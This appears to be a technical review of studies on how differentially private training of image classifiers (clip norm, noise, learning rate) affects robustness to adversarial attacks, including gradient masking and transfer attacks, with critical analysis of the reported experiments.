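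### Separating clipping from noise

Comparing SGD with DP-SGD can't show whether clipping or noise makes the model less robust, because DP-SGD adds both. Tursynbek and colleagues tried to isolate clipping by lowering the clip norm C while keeping the standard deviation of the noise constant, and found that smaller clip norms reduced robustness. But halving C at constant noise doubles the noise multiplier σ. The noise grows relative to the clipped gradients, so the experiment still mixes the two effects.

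Boenisch and colleagues trained some models with clipping but no noise, which allows a cleaner comparison. They trained two network designs, a version of LeNet and a custom network, on MNIST and attacked both with the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label. The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original in random steps while keeping the label wrong. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 correctly classified images for which 25,000 iterations produced an adversarial example within an L2 limit of r.

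| Training | Custom, r = 1 | Custom, r = 2 | LeNet, r = 1 | LeNet, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 19.1 | 83.2 | 27.5 | 79.4 |
| Clipping only, C = 1 | 19.5 | 65.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 17.0 | 71.7 | 41.2 | 77.9 |
| C = 1 with noise, σ = 1.3 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 38.5 | 75.7 |
| C = 3 with noise, σ = 1.3 | 26.6 | 77.6 | 41.3 | 81.3 |
| C = 5 with noise, σ = 1.3 | 51.3 | 94.2 | 49.7 | 82.1 |
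| C = 10 with noise, σ = 1.3 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 89.3 |

On the custom network at r = 1, the success rate rises from 21.6% at C = 1 to 86.9% at C = 10. All four models with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy budget.

At C = 10, adding noise with σ = 1.3 raises the attack's success rate on the custom network from 17.0% with clipping alone to 86.9%. At C = 1, the same noise raises the rate by only about two points, a difference that chance could produce with 1,000 images. Boenisch and colleagues give one figure per setting, so it is also unclear how much the rates would vary between training runs.

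Clipping alone made both networks harder to fool at r = 2, though only slightly for LeNet at C = 10. At r = 1, it made LeNet easier to fool. Clipping apparently left LeNet with more images very close to a boundary and more images far from one. Whether a private model is less robust than an ordinary one can therefore depend on r.

The Carlini-Wagner attack gives a similar picture. Boenisch and colleagues report the L2 size it needed to fool each model on every image, presumably as an average over the images. For LeNet, that size was 1.21 with SGD, 1.06 with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and 0.83 with C = 10. For the custom network, it was 1.20, 1.37 and 0.45, so the private model with C = 1 was harder to fool than the ordinary one. PGD also found every private LeNet easier to fool than the ordinary LeNet, while the custom networks with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 3 did about as well as the ordinary one or better.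 (On some custom networks with C = 10 and more noise, PGD stalls, so its success rates there are misleading.)

### How noise builds up in the weights

C matters so much when there is noise because the noise added to the weights is proportional to C. Each step of DP-SGD adds a random amount to every weight, with a standard deviation of ησC/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. These random amounts partly cancel out, so after T steps their total has a standard deviation of roughly √T · ησC/B, if the gradients don't correct it.

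Boenisch and colleagues used η = 0.05, B = 250 and 50 passes over the data, or 12,000 steps. At σ = 1.3, the accumulated noise per weight is about 0.03 for C = 1 and 0.3 for C = 10. Under TensorFlow's default settings, the first-layer weights of the custom network all start between −0.08 and 0.08. At C = 10, the noise could therefore overwhelm what the layer learns, unless the gradients counteract it. A filter with a large random component responds to pixel patterns unrelated to the shape of a digit, and an attacker can exploit those responses.

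Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, turn a similar idea into a theorem. They study a small convolutional network with one trained layer, m neurons per class and ReLU activations. Its inputs have two patches of d pixels each. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. They prove that, with high probability, the expected loss under the worst possible attack of size r is at most

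L̄ + O([T·C/m + √(T·d)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀] · r · d^(1−1/p)).

L̄ is an upper bound on the loss for clean inputs, σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise after division by the batch size (σC/B), σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, and p indicates the norm (2 for L2). The O hides constant factors. The expression in square brackets bounds the length of the neurons' weight vectors after T steps. Its first term comes from the gradients, its second from the added noise, and its third from the initial weights. The length matters because an L2 change of size r can alter a neuron's output by at most r times the length of its weight vector. In the proof, the first two terms are also multiplied by the learning rate, which is missing from the theorem as stated.

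Xu and Chen infer from the second term that the noise can make a network more vulnerable to attack. But that term is part of an upper limit on the loss, and the limit can rise without the loss itself rising.

There are also reasons to think the limit is far from the actual loss. Replacing σₙ with σC/B shows that the second term is √(d/T) · σ/B times the first. This factor is about a thousandth with the training settings of Boenisch and colleagues and d = 784. Unless the hidden constants are very unequal, removing the noise would hardly change the part of the limit that concerns the attack. The first term is even smaller for private training than for ordinary SGD whenever clipping has any effect, because the same proof for ordinary SGD would replace C with the length of the longest gradient, which is then greater than C.

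The proof also assumes the attacker's change can line up with the weight vectors of all neurons at once. Noise pushes each neuron's weights in a different random direction, so no single change can fully exploit all of them. With 32 neurons per class, half of them active, the random parts add up to about an eighth of what the proof allows.

Xu and Chen prove a lower bound on the expected loss only for clean inputs, and it increases with the square of σₙ. The bound also applies under attack, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the loss under attack is at least as high as the clean loss. The theory therefore shows that enough noise makes the network worse in general, but not that an attack harms a private network more than an ordinary one.

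Their experiments provide some support for the stronger claim. On artificial data that matched the theory, the loss under PGD at r = 0.02 rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked only private models, all with ε = 3 and C = 0.1, so those results can't show what privacy changed.

Xu and Chen made the MNIST digits smaller by adding a border around each image and scaling the result back to the original size. The table gives the private models' accuracy (in %) on clean images and under PGD at r = 4/255.

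| Padding ratio | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97 | 95 |
| 50% | 95 | 50 |
| 62% | 94 | 20 |
| 75% | 86 | 1 |

Accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%, although the privacy budget was the same in every row. A private model's robustness evidently depends heavily on the data as well as the training settings. Smaller digits probably make ordinary models easier to fool too, since the attacker has fewer meaningful pixels to overcome.

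### How clipping could make a model more robust

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argue that private training can make models harder to fool. Their theory covers a linear classifier for two equally common classes, one more variable than the other.

Suppose a model has a single input value, which is normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in one class, and around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the other. On clean data, the best boundary is at about −0.50, close to the narrow class, because few of that class's values lie that far from their mean. The error rate there is 1.8%. An attacker who can shift every value by r = 0.3 can push many of the narrow class's values across this boundary, which raises the error rate to 11.2%. The best boundary against this attack is at about −0.29, with an error rate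 of 2.7% on clean data and 6.4% under attack.

In ordinary training, the wider class has more influence on the boundary because more of its examples are on the wrong side or close to it, and such examples have larger gradients. This moves the boundary towards the narrow class and away from the robust position. If C is small enough, clipping gives every example a gradient of the same length, so each example has equal influence and the two classes balance. Bu and Zhang conclude that private training, unlike ordinary training, can settle at the robust boundary.

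The balance argument, however, applies to every boundary position, not only the robust one. Bu and Zhang train only the position of the boundary, so each example's gradient is a single number. Once complete clipping makes these numbers the same size, they differ only in sign, which depends only on the example's class. The gradients of two equally large classes therefore cancel out wherever the boundary is. Complete clipping stops the gradients from moving the boundary towards the fragile position, but it doesn't make them move it towards the robust one.

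With a less extreme C, examples that the model already classifies confidently have gradients shorter than C, so they stay unclipped and can still shift the boundary. In Bu and Zhang's simulation, private training ended up close to the best boundary for an attack of r = 0.075. They also prove that any boundary on the robust side of the clean-data optimum is the best linear choice against an attack of some size. The proof does not depend on how the boundary was produced, so experiments are needed to show whether real private training reaches that side.

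They also leave out the noise, reasoning that it adds scatter without changing the average gradient. If they are right, clipping without noise should bring the same gain. Boenisch and colleagues' results partly support this. Clipping alone made the custom network harder to fool at r = 2, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes of size 1.38 to 1.41 against it instead of 1.20. For LeNet, however, the required size fell slightly, from 1.21 to about 1.1.

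### Changing only the learning rate

Bu and Zhang tested different learning rates on CIFAR-10 at a fixed privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. They took a large network that others had pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained a new final layer privately. They scaled every example's gradient to the same length, so they didn't have to choose C. The table shows accuracy (in %) on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD with an L-infinity limit of 2/255. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between private and ordinary training, because ordinary training leaves the gradients at their original lengths.

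| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, attacked | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36 | 75.45 | – | – |
| 1/128 | 87.33 | 78.92 | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.45 | 81.03 | – | – |
| 1/32 | 90.76 | 80.96 | 94.23 | 79.32 |
| 1/16 | 91.76 | 78.87 | 94.31 | 79.57 |
| 1/8 | 92.50 | 72.77 | 94.38 | 74.18 |
| 1/4 | 92.54 | 58.29 | 94.46 | 66.20 |
| 1/2 | 92.70 | 26.97 | 94.60 | 55.87 |
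| 1 | – | – | 94.39 | 46.00 |
| 2 | – | – | 94.21 | 41.75 |
| 4 | – | – | 93.84 | 45.21 |

Changing only the learning rate moves the private model's accuracy under attack between 26.97% and 81.03%. The best ordinary model reaches 79.57%, slightly below the best private one. Choosing the learning rate by clean accuracy would produce the least robust private model, which gains about three points of clean accuracy over the most robust one but loses 54 points under attack.

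Ordinary training, which uses neither clipping nor noise, shows a similar pattern. High learning rates must therefore also harm robustness in a way that doesn't depend on clipping or noise, and private training seems to make the harm worse.

Bu and Zhang also varied the budget and the strength of the attack. For the next table, they chose the training settings either for clean accuracy, following earlier work on private training, or for robustness at r = 2/255.

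| Model and settings | Clean | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2, chosen for clean accuracy | 92.87 | 33.21 | 0.16 |
| Private, ε = 8, chosen for clean accuracy | 93.64 | 68.90 | 28.09 |
| Ordinary, chosen for clean accuracy | 94.55 | 59.56 | 15.99 |
| Private, ε = 2, chosen for robustness | 89.69 | 81.05 | 68.85 |
| Private, ε = 8, chosen for robustness | 91.22 | 83.02 | 71.08 |
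| Ordinary, chosen for robustness | 94.29 | 79.79 | 53.56 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 93.42 | 89.07 | 83.07 |

At r = 4/255, the robust private model with ε = 2 beats its ordinary counterpart by 15 points. This gap may overstate the private model's advantage because Bu and Zhang chose both models' settings at r = 2/255. An ordinary model tuned for r = 4/255 might have closed some of the gap by giving up clean accuracy, as the private model did. Adversarial training protects the ordinary model much better than private training does, and it barely reduces clean accuracy.

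### Do the robust private models only look robust?

Bu and Zhang attacked their models with PGD, FGSM, iterative FGSM and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All of these attacks follow the target's gradients. They ran no transfer attacks and no black-box attacks such as the boundary attack, so gradient masking could have made some of their private models look more robust than they are.

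They give the step size of PGD on CIFAR-10 as 0.1, without a unit. If it is on the same scale as r, it is more than six times the limit of 4/255. Each step would then push every pixel to one end of its allowed range, making the attack crude. But APGD adjusts its step size automatically and gave almost the same accuracy against the robust private models, 68.85% at ε = 2 and 71.06% at ε = 8, so the step size probably made little difference.

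Two other results are also evidence against strong gradient masking on CIFAR-10. PGD did slightly better than one-step FGSM, as expected of an iterative attack. At r = 16/255, the robust private model with ε = 2 classified only 1.2% of images correctly, so its gradients were useful enough for a strong attack to succeed. A gradient-free attack would have been a more direct test.

Their results on other datasets are mixed. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, they trained a whole network from scratch with settings chosen for clean accuracy. APGD at r = 4/255 left the ordinary model with 53.4% accuracy and the private models with 67.1% at ε = 2 and 73.7% at ε = 8. Private training helped against this attack, even though it lowered clean accuracy by three to four points.

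On MNIST, the private model with ε = 2 was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one under PGD at r = 16/255 (77.7% against 82.1%), while the one with ε = 8 was more accurate (85.8%). The ordinary model was rather fragile compared with Tursynbek and colleagues', which kept 80.4% accuracy at r = 0.1, a limit about 1.6 times as large. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because the ordinary models they used for comparison had different architectures and training settings.

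On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the models had to recognise smiles, and the results depended on the network. Under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, the private vision transformers had between 1.42% and 10.35% accuracy, compared with 0.08% for the ordinary one. The ResNet-18 models, private or not, all had about 1% accuracy or less. Under a weaker PGD attack, with an L2 limit of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet-18 had 66.9% accuracy and the private ones had between 47.0% and 57.4%. Bu and Zhang hadn't searched for robust settings in this case, so the ResNet-18 results show only that private training with plausible settings can still produce a more fragile model.

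### What the privacy budget determines

Neither C nor the learning rate affects the privacy budget, yet these two settings account for the largest differences in the experiments above. They are also closely related. If every gradient in a batch is longer than C, a step of DP-SGD moves the weights by

−(ηC/B) · (sum of the gradients scaled to length 1 + σz),

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. C and η appear only as a product, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Bu and Zhang's tests of many combinations on CIFAR-10 fit this: the best results lie along a diagonal, with smaller values of C going with higher learning rates. When Boenisch and colleagues raised C at a fixed learning rate, they were therefore partly raising the learning rate as well.

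C has a further effect once many gradients are shorter than C, as tends to happen late in training when the model classifies most examples correctly. Raising C then adds noise without lengthening those gradients. This probably explains why C = 10 did little harm without noise and a great deal of harm with it. (With some other optimisers, such as private versions of Adam, the value of C largely cancels out if it is small.)

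The budget still matters when the other settings let a lot of noise into the weights. For LeNet with C = 10, raising σ from 1.3 to 3 increased the boundary attack's success rate at r = 1 from 57.2% to 91.5%. With C = 1, the same change in σ increased it only from 38.5% to 40.9%. Similarly, Bu and Zhang found that tightening the budget from ε = 8 to ε = 2 lowered accuracy at r = 2/255 by 36 points with the settings chosen for clean accuracy, but by only two points with those chosen for robustness.

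An attacker who knows only a target's ε knows little about how easy the target is to fool. The custom networks with C = 1 and C = 10 at σ = 1.3 have the same ε. At r = 1, the boundary attack fools the C = 1 network about as often as an ordinary model and the C = 10 network four times as often.

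## When a private model only looks robust

Boenisch and colleagues got opposite results from two attacks on the same private models, which were custom networks trained on MNIST with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3. PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 eventually fooled the ordinary network on every image, but against the private networks it stopped making progress after about 10 steps and never reached 100% success. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 1 for 98.3% of the images at σ = 2 and 93.6% at σ = 3, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network.

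Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for the PGD plateau than real protection from heavy noise. When a model's gradients are masked, they mislead attacks that follow them, but other methods can still fool the model easily. Tursynbek and colleagues saw a similar plateau in 2020 and, according to Boenisch and colleagues, took it to mean that DP-SGD can improve privacy and robustness together.

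### Three ways for gradients to mislead

An attack such as PGD works if the gradient at an image points roughly towards nearby adversarial examples. If the gradient points elsewhere, the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms of this problem.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds every pixel to black or white, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors can have the same effect.
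- **Random gradients** come from models that draw random numbers when they classify an image. A gradient computed with one draw may be no use for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, less than a trillionth of it reaches the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six completely and the seventh partially. To do so, they replaced operations that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations, averaged gradients over many random draws, and rewrote long computations in terms of other variables.

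DP-SGD adds noise only during training. The finished model has fixed weights and returns the same gradient every time for a given input, so random gradients can't explain the plateau.

Numerical error is a plausible cause. PGD usually follows the gradient of a loss computed from probabilities. Suppose the correct label's score is 110 higher than every other score. Each wrong label then has a probability of about e^−110, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format and rounds to zero. This makes the gradient of the loss exactly zero. PGD works with tiny gradients because it uses only their signs, but zero has no sign, so the image doesn't change. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem by using the raw scores.

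*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents such a failure in networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks were often so confident that their two output probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so the attacks received zero gradients. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem. No one has reported trying this on private models, although it would only require rerunning PGD with a loss based on raw scores.

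### The seven checks

Boenisch and colleagues take seven checks from earlier work. A model with useful gradients should meet all of them:

1. Iterative attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks.
2. White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box attacks.
3. Gradient-based attacks succeed more often than gradient-free attacks.
4. Attacks with no limit on the change succeed on every image.
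5. More iterations raise the success rate.
6. A larger r raises the success rate.
7. White-box attacks succeed more often than transfer attacks from a similar surrogate.

The fifth check needs care because every good attack reaches a plateau. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises running an attack until doubling the number of iterations no longer helps, since only then has it converged. A plateau is suspicious when it lies below the success rate of another attack with the same limit.

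The seventh check makes transfer attacks useful for measuring robustness as well as for attacking models. Suppose PGD with a limit of r = 0.3 fools a private model on 60% of images, while examples crafted on an ordinary surrogate with the same limit fool it on 70%. Anyone with the private model's weights could have used those transferred examples too, so the model is vulnerable on at least 70% of images, and PGD missed some of them when it followed the model's own gradients.

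Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. A good first choice is the undefended version of the model, which for a private model is the same architecture trained with ordinary SGD. They also recommend using adversarial examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence and comparing attacks image by image. In the example above, PGD and the transfer attack might succeed on different images and together fool the model on 80% of all images.

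A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target models are. A private model may have weaknesses that no ordinary surrogate shares.

Passing the other checks doesn't prove that a model is robust either. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a defence that had obfuscated gradients but showed none of the five warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed.

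### Why the plateau is not robustness

The comparison between PGD and the boundary attack is imperfect because their limits used different norms. An L2 change of size 1 could alter a single pixel by 1, which exceeds PGD's limit of 0.3 per pixel. A change of the same L2 size fits within PGD's limit if it is spread evenly over at least 12 pixels. The boundary attack usually changes many more pixels than that, but its changes aren't guaranteed to fit.

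The Carlini-Wagner attack closes most of the gap for the model with σ = 2, which it fooled with an L2 change of only 0.29. A change of that size can't alter any pixel by more than 0.29, so it always lies within PGD's limit. If 0.29 is an average over the images, PGD missed adversarial examples within its limit on many of them. At σ = 3 the attack needed a change of 0.50, so the change for a typical image is no longer guaranteed to fall within that limit.

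LeNet models trained with the same values of σ and C showed no plateau, and PGD fooled them more easily as the noise increased. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that masking comes from a combination of noise, a high clip norm and the architecture.

### What the gradients look like

Boenisch and colleagues then measured gradients for a batch of test images. At the first dense layer (the first layer after the convolutions), the ordinary custom network's gradients ranged from about −10 to 10. In the private versions with σ = 1.3, they ranged from about −50 to 50 for C between 1 and 5, and from about −200 to 200 for C = 10. The private models also had a larger share of gradients that were exactly zero, and in the custom network this share grew with C. In the LeNet models, gradient magnitudes followed the same trend less clearly, and the share of zeros did not differ markedly between privacy settings.

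Boenisch and colleagues suggest that these properties explain why PGD stalled. Their evidence is indirect, because an attack follows the gradient with respect to the pixels and they report magnitudes only for a layer deep inside the network. To reach the pixels from that layer, the gradient passes back through two convolutional and two pooling layers, which can enlarge it, shrink it or cancel parts of it.

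Large gradients alone shouldn't stop PGD. It uses only their sign, so a gradient of 200 moves a pixel exactly as far as a gradient of 0.002. But large gradients could be a symptom of a loss that changes steeply and irregularly, so that the best direction at one point is wrong a short step away. Zeros inside the network are normal, because a ReLU neuron that is switched off passes no gradient back. They stop the attack only if they block every path to a pixel. Measuring how often the pixel gradient is exactly zero, and how often its sign changes between steps, would distinguish between these explanations.

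The settings for this measurement were also mild. PGD stalled at σ = 2 and 3, but it could fool the models with σ = 1.3 on almost every image. Their larger gradients and extra zeros therefore don't by themselves indicate masking that would defeat an attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for its extent, which seems to suit private models better than a yes-or-no test.

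### Three models chosen to mask their gradients

Boenisch and colleagues also looked for privacy settings that cause masking while keeping accuracy relatively high. The table compares three custom networks they present, m1 to m3, all trained with σ = 2, with the ordinary custom network. The last column shows the L2 size of the changes that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool each model on every image.

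| Model | C | Passes over the data | Boundary attack, r = 1 | Boundary attack, r = 2 | Carlini-Wagner size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 50 | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| m1 | 5 | 50 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.34 |
| m2 | 6 | 40 | 80.7% | 95.2% | 1.64 |
| m3 | 7 | 20 | 82.7% | 99.8% | 1.82 |

PGD reached a plateau on all three, and neither more steps nor a larger r helped. Boenisch and colleagues raised the L-infinity limit as high as 3, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues note that at a limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. An attack that still fails on some images at a larger limit must be faulty. Most of the gradients in these models were zero, and the rest were extremely large, up to about 1,000 at m1's first dense layer.

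m3 looks like the most robust of the four models in the Carlini-Wagner column, but it is far more fragile than the ordinary network under the boundary attack. The boundary attack found an adversarial example within a distance of 1 for 82.7% of the images and within 2 for nearly all the others, so the average distance to the nearest one can't be much more than 1.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes about 50% larger than that. It passed the fourth check with a 100% success rate, but it too seems to have followed misleading gradients and stopped at examples farther away than necessary. Confident probabilities can't fully explain why these three models look robust, because the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't use probabilities.

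Several of the examples it produced for m3 were completely black. These look more like failed searches than signs that the model can be fooled only by turning the image into a member of another class. Boenisch and colleagues mention that possibility, but the boundary attack's results make it unlikely here. The black images may also distort the average. Erasing a typical MNIST digit takes an L2 change of about 9, so if 5% of the examples were black, they would contribute about 0.45 to the average of 1.82.

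### Transfer to and from the masked models

Boenisch and colleagues tested how well the Carlini-Wagner examples transfer between models. Each row of the table is a surrogate, with the size of its changes in brackets, and each column is a target. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | Ordinary custom | Ordinary LeNet | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary custom (1.20) | 100 | 2 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
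| Ordinary LeNet (1.21) | 2 | 100 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| m1 (1.34) | 8 | 8 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| m2 (1.64) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| m3 (1.82) | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 100 |

They describe transfer among these models as significantly higher than in their main transfer experiment, and cite the seventh check as evidence of masking. The figures only partly support this, because transfer is high from the ordinary networks to the masked ones but at most 10% between the three masked models.

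In the main experiment, the ordinary custom network's examples fooled the private models only 4% to 10% of the time. The surrogate and the size of the changes were the same here, so the increase to between 20% and 24% must come mainly from the targets. Masked models are evidently easier to fool with examples made on another model.

The rates in the bottom three rows are harder to interpret. Examples from m1 to m3 fooled the ordinary networks 8% to 10% of the time, while examples from the private models in the main experiment fooled the ordinary network at most 3% of the time. Larger changes probably explain part of the difference, since m1 to m3 needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82, while the main experiment's private models with C = 3, 5 and 10 needed only 0.45 to 1.17. But size can't explain all of it, because the private model with C = 1 needed slightly larger changes than m1 (1.37), yet its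 examples fooled the ordinary custom network only 3% of the time, compared with 8% for m1's. Black images probably raise m3's rates as well, since a classifier given a black image will usually get the original digit wrong.

The test also doesn't really perform the seventh check, which compares a transfer attack with a direct attack on the same target. Here the direct Carlini-Wagner attack did better every time, at 100% against at most 24% for transfer. A proper version would run PGD on the ordinary network at a fixed r, apply the examples to m1, and compare the result with PGD run on m1 itself. Boenisch and colleagues ran PGD transfer at a fixed r in their main experiment, but only with σ = 1.3, where running PGD directly also worked.

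Masking causes a different problem when the private model is the surrogate, because the attacker then depends on its gradients. If PGD stalls, many of the examples won't fool even the surrogate, and those that do may exploit irregularities in its loss that no other model shares. An attacker can avoid this by training the surrogate with a lower C, attacking it with a gradient-free method, or using an ordinary surrogate. Low transfer from a masked surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust.

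Adversarial examples can also transfer poorly when PGD does not stall on the surrogate. With σ = 1.3 and C = 10, PGD fooled the private surrogate on 99% of images, but the resulting examples transferred worse than those from any other surrogate in the main experiment.

### How to test a private model now

Recent guidance relies less on any single attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that measured robustness depends heavily on an attack's settings and implementation, and describes AutoAttack as a response to this problem. AutoAttack is a fixed set of complementary attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and it needs no tuning. Many published defences that had seemed reliable did much worse when AutoAttack's inventors tested them with it.

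*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares implementations of gradient-based attacks under a common protocol and ranks them on a public leaderboard. AttackBench can help a tester avoid a badly implemented PGD, but a better gradient-based attack may still fail on a model with masked gradients.

*Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model for masking before reporting any robustness figure. On CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, 92% of the screening's flags were correct, but that figure does not measure how many masked models it missed. *Auto-ART* also tests in several norms, and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading models. None of these three tools was designed specifically for private models.

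Such testing would help assess Bu and Zhang's claim that private models can be more robust than ordinary ones. They ran only gradient-based attacks, so the second, third and seventh checks have not been done. Two of the attacks, iterative FGSM and PGD, gave identical accuracies to two decimal places, and Carlini and colleagues specifically advise against counting such near-duplicates as separate evidence.

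Bu and Zhang already had a suitable surrogate for the seventh check in their ordinary model, which shares the private models' pretrained network. If adversarial examples transferred from it at r = 4/255 reduced the accuracy of the robust private model with ε = 2 below the 68.85% measured under PGD, that would show PGD had overestimated the model's robustness.

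## Why examples carry over, and what privacy noise changes

An adversarial example transfers if the change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) attribute the size of the increase in the target's loss to three factors: the size of the target's gradient, how closely it aligns with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies between training runs. They studied models trained without differential privacy, but DP-SGD could affect all three factors.

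### The loss a transferred example adds

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient for the same image. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, a change δ raises the target's loss by about g·δ, which is each pixel's gradient times its change, summed over all pixels. The attacker can't compute g, so they pick the change that raises the surrogate's loss the most. Under an L2 limit, that change has length r and points along ĝ:

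δ = r · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂.

Inserting this into g·δ gives

extra loss on the target ≈ r · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a direct attack ĝ equals g, so the cosine is 1 and the extra loss is r · ‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is g = (3, 4), and the perturbation has length r = 0.1. Since g has length 5, a direct attack adds 0.5 to the loss. If the surrogate's gradient is ĝ = (2, 0), the attacker changes only the first pixel, which adds 0.3. The ratio of the two increases is 3/5, which equals the cosine between g and ĝ. A surrogate gradient of (20, 0) would give the same result because only its direction matters.

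Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker makes the FGSM change, which adds r times the sum of sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ to the target's loss. Changing a pixel where the two gradients have opposite signs lowers the target's loss, which never happens in a direct attack. Agreement between signs plays the same role here as the cosine, which is exact only for L2.

The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. If examples made on model A raise model B's loss by more than B's examples raise A's, this account implies that, under an L2 limit, B has the larger gradient. Boenisch and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry, with examples transferring more easily from ordinary models to private ones than from private models to ordinary ones.

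The formula leaves out the variability of the surrogate's loss, which Demontis and colleagues define as the variance of the loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh data from the same source. This variability matters because an attack with many steps can overfit to one surrogate.

### How well the account fits ordinary classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST images of 8s and 9s, using L2 attacks. They trained six types of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and ran the experiment ten times.

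For every model type with usable gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. Strongly regularised models were also better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Their loss varied less between training sets. The cosine correlated with the ratio of the target's error rate under transfer to its error rate under direct attack, as the formula predicts. A second set of experiments, on Android malware, confirmed the main results.

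Katzir and Elovici's MNIST examples fooled random forests far more often than networks. A tree examined by Demontis and colleagues helps explain why. One of its nodes labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer. The account above applies to smooth models, so it doesn't cover forests, which have no gradients to follow.

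Gradient sizes are hard to compare between different kinds of model. In the MNIST experiment, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles their gradients without changing any label, because the correct label's lead over the others doubles too. The loss gradient also depends on the model's confidence. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, it is (1 − p) times as large as the gradient of that lead, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the loss gradient ten times smaller, even if the lead is just as sensitive to the pixels.

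These problems affect comparisons between private and ordinary models, which often differ in confidence. A safer measure is how much of the *margin* an attack removes, where the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score.

It is also unclear whether private training resembles strong or weak regularisation. Private training limits how closely a model can fit individual records, as regularisation does, but its noise makes repeated training runs differ more. In these experiments, high variability was associated with poor surrogates.

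### A linear example

This example is illustrative and does not model any network that researchers have tested. An ordinary linear classifier has 100 inputs and 100 weights, some 0.1 and some −0.1. Its margin is the sum of each input times its weight, so the gradient of the margin is the same whatever the input values are. A private version adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight.

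The attacker can change each input by r = 0.05. The table shows how much margin the target loses on average. The last column repeats the calculation with an L2 limit of 0.5, the L2 length of a 0.05 change in each of the 100 inputs.

| Attacker uses | Target | Margin lost, L-infinity | Margin lost, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary surrogate | Private | 0.50 | 0.50 |
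| The target itself | Private | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Private surrogate | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Private surrogate | Private, with its own noise | 0.34 | 0.35 |

An ordinary surrogate has the right sign for all 100 of the ordinary model's weights. The change to each input then removes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of margin, or 0.50 across all 100 inputs. Against a private target, the same change removes more margin where the noise enlarged a weight and less where it shrank or reversed one. These differences average out because the attacker chose the change without seeing the noise.

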